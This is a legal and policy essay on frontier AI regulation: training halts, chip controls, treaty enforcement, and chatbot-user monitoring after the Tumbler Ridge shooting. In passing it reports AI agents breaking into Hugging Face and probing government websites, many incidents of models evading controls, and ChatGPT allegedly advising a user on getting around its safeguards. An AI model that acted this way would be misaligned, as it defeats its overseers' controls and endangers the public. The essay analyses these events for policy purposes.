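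California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law leaves each company to decide when a model is too dangerous to train. The state can penalise a company for continuing after a certain test result only if the company's plan said it would stop.

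Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI policy elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already borrowed much of the law for its RAISE Act. An earlier version of that Act would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature dropped the ban in a deal with the governor.

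At the federal level, the only limits are promises by the companies. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for four layers of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and independent supervision at board level (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), so nobody could enforce it, though a company that advertised its audits and then skipped them might face a claim for misleading customers.

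A presidential order of 2 June had already led to a voluntary federal process for reviewing frontier models. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI President on the White House Executive Order* (2026) welcomed the order but said "voluntary frameworks are not enough". The government then kept the details confidential, and campaigners objected in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026).

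### Proposals for a power to stop

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the power these laws lack. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, so officials could use that power against his own company as well as its competitors.

Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. The government could use "a well-defined administrative process" to block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports these details but mentions no penalty for a company that ignores a block. The plan stops short of a full licensing system, because a company could go ahead without prior permission unless the government objected.

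The outline also includes a "speed limit", which would make developers wait before using a much stronger new model to help build its successors. AI models already help with this work, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with that help. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The gap is some evidence for his view that nobody should rely on companies to regulate themselves.

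He would let states pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, but adds that liability is not enough on its own. A company that caused millions of deaths could never pay for them, so the prospect of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent them.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Democrats take control of Congress in January and have promised AI legislation, but Steven Cohen, a Columbia University professor whom Stanton interviewed, expects the administration to veto it.

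Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if it is built with current methods, wants all companies to stop together. Its draft treaty of November 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and monitor smaller ones. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods.

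### Controlling the chips

A company with 100,000 H100 chips could pass MIRI's training limit in about seven hours, before inspectors could find the site, so the draft also controls chips. Anyone with chips whose combined computing power exceeds that of 16 H100s would have to keep them at a monitored site. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the limit.

Controls like those on poisons suit AI chips fairly well, because a frontier developer needs many of them and large data centres are hard to hide. But hospitals and universities use the same chips, and MIRI's limit of 16 chips would also restrict many laboratories that could never train a frontier model.

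American export law already requires licences to send the most advanced chips to certain countries. Amodei wants Congress to go further, and Mowshowitz lists three bills that he supports. The Chip Security Act would require a way to check where exported chips are, the AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress block sales to adversaries, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict exports of chipmaking machines. All three are aimed at foreign buyers, so they would not stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States.

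Any limit based on chips or operations also weakens with time. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers can build equally capable models with less computing, so more of these models fall below a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold brings more harmless users under the rules. MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to prevent these efficiency gains, but they raise the free-speech problems of banning scientific papers.

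### Finding a law that permits the order

Suppose that in government tests, a developer's latest model guided people with no scientific training through most of the steps of making a dangerous virus. The developer has begun a month-long training run for a much stronger successor. On the second day, the president orders the developer to stop the run.

The company's lawyers would first ask which statute allows the order. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three because neither an Act of Congress nor the emergency gave him that power.

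Government lawyers might turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which presidents use for sanctions. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v Trump*, by six votes to three, that the Act's power to "regulate" imports did not let the president impose tariffs. An order to halt training is closer to the Act's wording, because the Act lets the president block and prohibit the use of property. However, the threat must come largely from abroad, and some foreign country or national must have an interest in the property. An American company training a model on its own chips in Texas would hardly meet these conditions. The government could point to foreign spies who want to steal the model's weights. But three of the six justices in the majority also said that a president needs clear permission from Congress for powers of such economic importance.

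The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, is no better suited to halting AI development, because its purpose is to get things made. It lets the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025.

Florida is trying to use older law. In June 2026 its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI for deceptive trade practices and for creating a public nuisance. A federal judge returned the case to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. In the motion, he argues that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the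 mast" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*).

The deception claim is a weak basis for that request. If a company misleads customers about safety, a court can order it to stop misleading them without ordering it to stop building models. Nuisance law fits better. Judges have long been able to close a gunpowder store in a town before it explodes, though they usually want proof that the harm is very likely. Even with that proof, a county judge would in effect be setting a rule for the whole country. OpenAI replied that it wants policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Before the motion, it had announced a pause in training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

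### Acting before a hearing

Suppose Congress passes a law like the one Amodei proposes. The company would then ask for a hearing before it had to stop.

American officials do not always have to grant a hearing before they act. In 1906 Chicago health inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a cold store were rotten and demanded them for destruction. The company that owned the store refused, and the city stopped all deliveries to and from the building. In *North American Cold Storage v Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court held that the city could destroy bad food at once, because the food's owner could sue afterwards and would win damages if it had been sound. The company argued that frozen poultry would keep for three months, which left enough time for a hearing. The court rejected this argument and said the legislature could decide whether a hearing had to come first.

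*Hodel v Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) is closer to a training halt. Congress had told mine inspectors to stop work immediately if it put the public in imminent danger. A mining company could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. The Supreme Court upheld the scheme, partly because the law set specific standards for the inspectors. A power to halt AI training that poses "unacceptable" risks would be harder to defend if the law didn't define which risks qualify.

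The case for acting before a hearing is in one way stronger with AI than it was in Chicago. The city could not have restored poultry it had destroyed, but a developer saves copies of a model as it trains and can resume from the last one. A mistaken halt loses some days of work, while a mistaken delay may let the company finish a model that somebody steals. But a prompt hearing afterwards matters more with AI, because nobody can examine a half-trained model and be sure what the finished one will do, whereas Chicago's inspectors could open a barrel and smell the meat.

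Some of the evidence might be secret. In *Ralls v Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged an order to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. A federal appeal court held that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before losing its property. A British terrorism suspect gets more under *AF (No 3)*, which entitles him to know the substance of the allegations even if the evidence is secret.

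### Who pays for the halt

The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized the chips and used them, the government would have to pay the owners. An order to leave the chips idle only restricts their use, and courts rarely award compensation for such restrictions. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to treat a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe as automatically requiring compensation. It favoured weighing the economic loss, the owners' reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action.

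A developer stopped for a month would probably lose on all three. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, 100,000 idle chips cost about $5 million a day, or $144 million over a month, but the company could use many of them for other work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has voluntarily put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and that Amodei wrote that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. A company whose only product was permanently banned would have a stronger claim, unless a court regarded the product as a public danger.

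A government may still have reason to compensate a company when the law doesn't require it. As with quarantine, a government that halts a training run by mistake makes one company bear the cost of everyone's safety. Companies that expect compensation also have less reason to hide their work. But paying in full would reward a developer for starting a reckless project, so Congress could limit full compensation to companies that had reported the run and followed the safety rules.

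### How much evidence officials need

The best-known judicial test comes from a challenge to the European Union's 1998 ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU banned it because it might breed resistant bacteria that could infect people. Pfizer, the only manufacturer, argued that nobody had shown this happening, and the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk.

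The EU court upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002). It applied the precautionary principle, under which officials may act against a serious risk before scientists have established how large it is. The court held that officials need not wait for people to fall ill, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk based on conjecture. They must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allow. They may depart from their experts' advice if they give reasons of equal scientific quality.

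American law can be more demanding. In a 1980 case on benzene, which causes cancer, the Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit because the agency had not first found a significant risk. According to the leading opinion, a one-in-a-billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water was plainly insignificant, but a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance.

The order to halt the virus-capable model's successor would probably pass the *Pfizer* test, because officials have test results for the earlier model and good reason to expect the next to be more capable. A halt based only on the argument that a very intelligent machine might seize power would be harder to justify, though less so than a few years ago. Florida's motion cites cases in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to hack US government websites. Walker and Lotz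 report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, most of them not known to have done harm. Such incidents are evidence that models evade controls, but much weaker evidence that the next model would cause a catastrophe.

The formula for weighing detention against missed attacks gives a very low threshold for ordering a halt. American agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a halt that costs $144 million is as bad as losing about 11 lives. If the finished model might lead to 10 million deaths and a halt would certainly prevent them, officials should act when the chance of those deaths is above about one in a million. But Amodei expects AI to speed up medicine, and if a month's delay led to the deaths of 10,000 patients, the threshold would be one in a thousand. If a rival was about to finish an equally dangerous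 model, halting one company would prevent little and the threshold would be higher still. Nobody knows these figures well, so a court should insist on real evidence before it considers the size of the possible disaster.

Supporters of early action say that proof comes too late. The surest way to learn whether a model can design a virus is to finish training it and test it, but by then its weights can be stolen. A law that required proof of harm would therefore allow every training run until one caused a disaster.

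Their opponents fear how officials would use a power to act on less evidence. Almost any new model carries some risk that somebody could call unacceptable. A large developer could tell regulators that a smaller competitor's methods were unsafe, and they might believe it because most experts work for large developers. Cohen told Stanton that governments need "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". Secrecy makes this kind of regulatory capture harder to detect.

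Congress could meet much of both objections by letting officials stop a training run for, say, 30 days when tests produce results that the law specifies, and by requiring them to publish their reasons and convince a judge before extending the order. That would not satisfy MIRI, whose proposed ban would last for years and would not depend on evidence about any particular model.

### Companies and people

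Measured in dollars, halting a large training run for a month does as much harm as detaining more than 200 innocent people, if detaining one person is as bad as losing 0.05 lives. Yet the law protects a detained person far more than it protects the company. The person loses part of his life, which money can't restore, while the company loses money, and its shareholders share that loss. The company also chose to enter a dangerous business. The European Convention on Human Rights gives companies rights to property and a fair hearing, but its right to liberty protects only human beings.

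That reasoning no longer holds once the state threatens a researcher with prison. She is then entitled to a criminal trial, and the offence must be clearly defined. A limit of 10^26 operations is clear enough, unlike a ban on "unacceptable risk". In *Staples v United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that a man could not be guilty of possessing an unregistered machine gun unless he knew that his rifle could fire automatically. For a serious training offence, a court would probably also require proof that the researcher knew the size of the run. Managers can face lighter penalties without such knowledge. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who was fined $250 over rats in one of its warehouses.

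The law also protects companies less than individuals from searches. Inspectors can usually get a warrant for business premises by showing that they are following a reasonable inspection plan, without suspecting anyone of a crime. In a few closely regulated trades, such as mining and gun dealing, they may not need a warrant. Amodei's plan would place outside evaluators inside each company with "roughly employee-like access". Congress could make this access a condition of training large models. But police still need probable cause to search a researcher's home. She can also refuse to give evidence that might incriminate her, a right that American law denies to companies.

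A government could also use a halt to punish opinions. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman" for his warnings about AI, and a president could use a vague safety power against a company whose chief executive annoys him. In *National Rifle Association v Vullo* (2024), the gun lobby accused New York's financial regulator of pressing insurers to drop it, and the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not use regulatory threats to suppress a group's speech. But a company has to prove the motive, and officials who halt one developer while sparing its competitors can often find a technical reason. Specific triggers and published test results would make it easier to compare the halted company with its competitors.

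### Enforcing a treaty at home

For the United States to join MIRI's treaty, two-thirds of the Senate would have to consent, and Congress would normally have to pass a law before prosecutors could charge anyone with violating it. A treaty could not authorise searches or punish speech in ways that the Bill of Rights forbids.

The Supreme Court set a further limit in *Bond v United States*, the case about irritant chemicals on a doorknob. It refused to apply a law implementing an international treaty to a local assault without a clear statement from Congress. It left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers over local matters that it otherwise lacks, as an older case about migratory birds had held. This hardly matters for a giant data centre, which Congress can regulate as interstate commerce, but it matters more for someone with 17 chips in a garage.

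European courts have also refused to enforce international decisions made without a fair process. The UN Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the measure in his case because he had never had a proper chance to see or answer the evidence. If an international body ordered a European company to stop training an AI model, the company could raise the same objection.

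### Force against countries outside the treaty

A treaty binds only the states that join it, but MIRI's draft allows members to take protective action against non-members, including force if nothing else works. For example, members might consider bombing a data centre if a non-member started a prohibited training run there.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto the resolution. A state may also defend itself against an armed attack, but training a model is not an armed attack.

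Some governments claim a right to strike first when an attack is imminent, citing a dispute from 1837. British forces had crossed the Niagara River at night and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that self-defence required a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". That test would be hard to meet for a strike on a month-long AI training run, because there is plenty of time for deliberation and the finished model might never harm anyone.

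Defenders of a military strike to stop AI training would say that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to prevent the harm arrives. If a finished model could copy itself beyond anyone's control, that chance might come during training, long before an attack. But the same reasoning would let a state bomb any neighbour whose weapons programme it feared. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor on similar grounds in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The target state may also misread the danger and retaliate, which could be catastrophic if it had nuclear weapons.

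A cyberattack on the data centre may also count as force if it does serious physical damage. Refusing to sell the country chips does not count as force, and states can do it without evidence of an imminent attack.

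## Monitoring AI users for signs of a planned attack

Training halts and chip controls restrict the companies that build AI models, but someone may still use a finished model to plan a killing. A company that runs a model on its own computers can read what people type into the model, so it could look for users who are planning attacks and report them to the police. A government could try to require companies to do this.

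### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for preventive surveillance in 2019. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" is that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless governments become far better at stopping individuals from doing harm and at cooperating with each other.

Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. In a world of 8 billion people, that makes over 8,000 bombers. If the police stopped 99% of them, more than 80 would remain, and each could destroy a city. States would therefore have to watch people closely enough to stop practically every bomber while they were still preparing.

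In Bostrom's illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software interprets the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. The officer can send the police or ask the wearer to explain. The system blurs intimate images, and supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom estimated that governments could cover the whole world for about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global economic output.

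He took no position on whether they should. He acknowledged that such a system could help a dictator survive a rebellion or a majority impose its beliefs, and that people who felt constantly recorded might stop saying anything provocative. He claimed only that the hypothesis gives governments an additional reason to strengthen preventive policing, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He also argued only for a capacity to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. Whether the system stayed within that limit would depend on who ran it, because a tag that detects bomb-making can also detect a political meeting.

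In an early reply, *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too heavily on governance. One can also accept Bostrom's argument and still reject the tags for now. His imaginary bomb needs only things that everyone has, whereas real weapons of mass destruction still take rare materials, equipment or skills, which governments can control without watching everyone.

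AI is making some of those skills cheaper. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. For one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, the median cost was $168. The models had the advantage that their safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. Companies can also use such models to find and repair their own weaknesses, a defence that has no equivalent against a nuclear bomb.

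Anyone who wants to misuse these models has to send requests to OpenAI's computers, where the company can look for signs of an attack. This monitoring is much narrower than Bostrom's because it covers only what people type into one service, not their whole lives. It also misses more, because people can download models with public weights and run them at home, where no company sees the requests.

### How companies look for dangerous users

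OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company checks conversations in ChatGPT. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave. When a tool flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the messages in context, including any pattern over time, and either dismisses the flag or sends the case for deeper investigation. The company bans users who have seriously broken its rules, and banned users can appeal to the company.

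OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company may report a user even if they have not spelled out the target, means and time of an attack.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. It gave no baseline for comparison (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*) and no breakdown (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*), so outsiders cannot tell how many of the referrals involved a planned attack. OpenAI has promised regular reports from early 2027.

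OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals to law enforcement. One reason is that American law requires companies to report the child abuse images they find. Software can also recognise a known image by matching the file, but when someone describes a new plan to hurt people, there is no file to match, so a person has to judge what the words mean.

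AI companies may have too few people to review disturbing messages. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with them. Other companies have disclosed less. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two times within six weeks that Anthropic reported conversations to the police, once over alleged threats to its chief executive, and finds no published threshold for either report.

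The system worked much as intended in a Florida case. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month, and noted places she often visited. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which alerted the local police. He pleaded guilty, and a court gave him eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring, according to Park (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, an article for a Korean news site. He had claimed to own several guns, though his lawyer later said he had none. Even here it is uncertain whether he would have attacked her, but he had named a victim and a deadline, which gave the company and the police a specific threat to act on.

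### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educator at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy*. About 25 other people were injured.

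OpenAI's systems had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, and the company banned it without telling the police (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026)). The flagged conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered referring her to the police but decided that the conversations did not warrant it (CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026)).

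*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an article by the American law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the account. According to the newspaper, some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

The policy OpenAI published in April 2026 required an "imminent" risk. If the company applied the same requirement in 2025, that may explain the decision, because the attack was still eight months away. Imminence is a sensible condition for using force, since there may be no time for anything milder, but it is a poor condition for passing on a warning, because the police can do most with a warning when they have time to investigate.

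The ban did little good by itself. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company discovered only after the police had named her (CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026)). A ban without a referral alerts the user but not the police. It may also separate what the user writes next from the history that made the company suspicious.

In September the magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to a user how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, and had advised her on getting around its safeguards. *Parliament to address AI safety* (Canadian Press, 2026) relays these details as allegations. If they are true, OpenAI failed to control its product as well as failing to warn anyone about her.

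Nobody knows whether a referral would have saved the victims. Police would have had some alarming conversations that did not clearly prove a crime. But they could have visited the shooter and asked about guns. Canadian police can get a warrant to seize someone's guns without proving a plan, if a judge finds reasonable grounds to believe that it is unsafe to leave the guns there. A coroner's inquest will consider the role of AI and how the shooter obtained her weapons, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

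### What changed afterwards

Within weeks Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, said the company would report the June 2025 account if it discovered it today. *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals* also reports that Canadian ministers had described a meeting with the company as "disappointing". In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*).

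OpenAI announced further changes on 30 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or purpose. A teacher preparing a lesson on Columbine will therefore get less information, though nobody will report her for asking.

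The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. The bill would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for handling crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. They would also have to report their criteria for notifying the police about dangerous users (JURIST, *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots*, 2026), but this would not require them to report any particular person. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, the bill would not make companies search proactively for harmful content, though regulations could require technology to block child abuse images.

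British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to go further and change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, a law professor interviewed by The Canadian Press, thinks existing offences and the bill will be enough.

The bill was still in committee on 5 December 2026, with amendments due in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Most of the argument there has been about its ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate. In evidence to the committee, the Canadian law professor Geist also raised how much the bill leaves to later regulations (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026).

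### What therapists owe to strangers

Victims' families may not have to wait for a new law if courts decide that OpenAI already had a duty to act. JURIST reports that lawsuits accuse the company of failing to notify the police, but that it is uncertain whether such a duty exists. The closest precedent is an American case about a psychologist.

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the therapist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. Officers held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

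In *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, this may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court put the victim's life above the patient's confidentiality. Justice Clark, dissenting, feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would have harmless people locked up to avoid lawsuits.

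Four years later the same court limited the duty. In *Thompson v County of Alameda* (1980), officials had released a boy who said he would kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that they had no duty to warn the neighbourhood, because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. Under these rulings, a therapist treating the Florida analyst would have had to act. It is less clear whether a therapist would have to act if a patient described shooting people in general.

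Canada's Supreme Court took a more flexible view of imminence in *Smith v Jones* (1999). A man awaiting sentence had told a psychiatrist hired by his lawyer about a detailed plan to kidnap and kill prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. The court allowed disclosure, but did not require it, because the danger to an identifiable group was clear, serious and imminent. It said a threat can be imminent if it creates urgency, even if the person means to carry it out some time in the future. That is a better test for a referral than one that requires an attack within days.

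A court should expect less of OpenAI's reviewers than of a therapist. A therapist has met the patient, can ask questions and has professional standards to follow. The reviewers see text from a stranger who may be writing a story, and they look at far more people. But it is harder to argue that they have no duty at all once several of them have read a user's account and discussed whether to call the police.

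Some evidence supports Justice Clark's fear. In a 2014 study, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and found that laws requiring therapists to warn were associated with about 5% more homicides. Dangerous patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided treating them. States that passed these laws may have differed in other ways, so one study cannot settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives.

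### American limits on compulsory monitoring

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies. If OpenAI chooses to read a user's messages and sends them to the police, officers do not need a warrant to read what its staff have read, but they generally need one to look further.

In *United States v Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software recognised an email attachment as a known image of child abuse. AOL forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, where an analyst opened it and looked at three other attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeal judge, held that the centre was part of the government or acted as its agent, because Congress had given it special powers and duties. It had therefore carried out a search when it opened material that nobody at AOL had examined. Ackerman's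 conviction survived because the investigators had acted in good faith.

A law that forced companies to search users' chats would probably make the Fourth Amendment apply to the companies too. In *Skinner v Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had strongly encouraged them. The court upheld the tests because their purpose was to keep trains safe. But in *Ferguson v Charleston* (2001), it ruled against a state hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and gave the results to the police. Compulsory monitoring of chatbot users would be more like the hospital's scheme if its main purpose was to alert the police.

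Congress has avoided this problem in its law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report images they find but expressly does not require them to search for them.

Police who want a user's full chat history may also need a warrant. In *Carpenter v United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that police had needed one to obtain 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from his phone company, even though the company already held the data. Years of conversations with a chatbot can reveal more about someone than his movements do, so the argument for a warrant is at least as strong. Companies may still hand over information without one in some emergencies. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, along with 146 ordinary requests for the content of users' data.

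### European limits

In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may intercept internet traffic in bulk and search it for chosen terms to find unknown threats. But a body independent of the government must authorise the operation in advance, officials must justify each stage, and an independent body must be able to review what they did. The court found that Britain had breached the right to privacy because a minister authorised the intelligence agencies' interception, the warrants did not describe the kinds of search terms, and analysts could search for a particular person without prior internal approval.

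The court also held that the intrusion grows as officials move from collecting data to reading one person's messages, so safeguards matter most at that last stage. A law that made AI companies scan conversations for the state would need similar protections when a reviewer opens an account and when the company passes it to the police.

Under Article 8 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, governments may not require online intermediaries to monitor everything they carry or store, or to look for signs of crime. But Article 18 requires services that host users' information to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This gives a company that dislikes reporting its customers a reason to monitor them less. It is unsettled how far the Act covers chatbots, which write replies as well as storing what users type.

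In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's highest court allowed governments to make phone and internet companies run automated analysis of all users' traffic and location data, but only for a limited time and against a serious threat to national security. The court also required a human to re-examine each match before officials take any measure against the user.

### From an alert to a restriction

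Suppose a warehouse worker in Sheffield spends a week complaining to a chatbot about his manager. He writes that he would like to shoot everyone at the Christmas party on the 18th, and mentions the shotgun he keeps for clay-pigeon shooting. He is angry but does not mean it.

| Step | Who decides | What they must conclude | Remedy for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Software | A score is above a level the company chose | None, because he never learns of it |
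| Ban | Company reviewer | He broke the company's rules | Appeal to the company |
| Referral | Company | The risk is imminent and credible | No clear one |
| Visit | Police | No set standard | Complaint about the police |
| Arrest | Constable | Reasonable suspicion of an offence, or that he is about to commit one | Release, and damages if the arrest was unlawful |
| Loss of his shotgun certificate | Chief constable | He can't keep the gun without danger to the public | Appeal to the Crown Court |
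| Binding over | Magistrates | They are sure there is a real risk of violence | Appeal to the Crown Court |

The reviewer might not report a single angry sentence to the police, but would probably report a message that mentioned a place, a date and a gun. The police would then visit the user. They need no particular level of suspicion to knock on his door and ask to talk, and he can normally refuse to let them in.

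The officers would struggle to name a crime he had already committed. A threat to kill is an offence only if the speaker intends someone to fear that he will carry it out, and this man was writing to a machine. He has no accomplice and no terrorist purpose, which rules out conspiracy and the offence of preparing a terrorist act. The officers could arrest him only if they reasonably suspected that he was about to attack or had committed some other offence.

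Taking the gun is the most likely restriction and probably the most useful. It removes his quickest way to kill anyone. He would lose a hobby, but he could appeal to a court. If the police found an ideological motive, ministers could consider a TPIM, which requires reasonable belief and is reviewed by the High Court.

A flagged user has more legal protection as the measures against him become more severe. This is sensible for any one person, but most people whom the software flags never reach a court. Protection is weakest at the referral, when the police go to a user's home on the judgement of a private company. He may never see the messages the company selected, and appealing a ban does not undo the referral. Even if the officers leave satisfied, they may keep a record of the visit, which could affect how they treat him next time.

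### People who stop asking

Monitoring also affects people who are never flagged. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by about a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance in June 2013. Reading these articles is lawful, and most of the people who stopped were presumably curious or worried.

The loss could be greater with chatbots, because people tell them things they would not tell a friend. Some people with obsessive-compulsive disorder have unwanted thoughts of hurting someone, which horrify them. One of them might ask a chatbot what the thoughts mean and learn that treatment exists. If she expects her question to bring a police visit, she may not ask anyone. A man who really is tempted by violence may also keep quiet and lose the chance for someone to talk him out of it.

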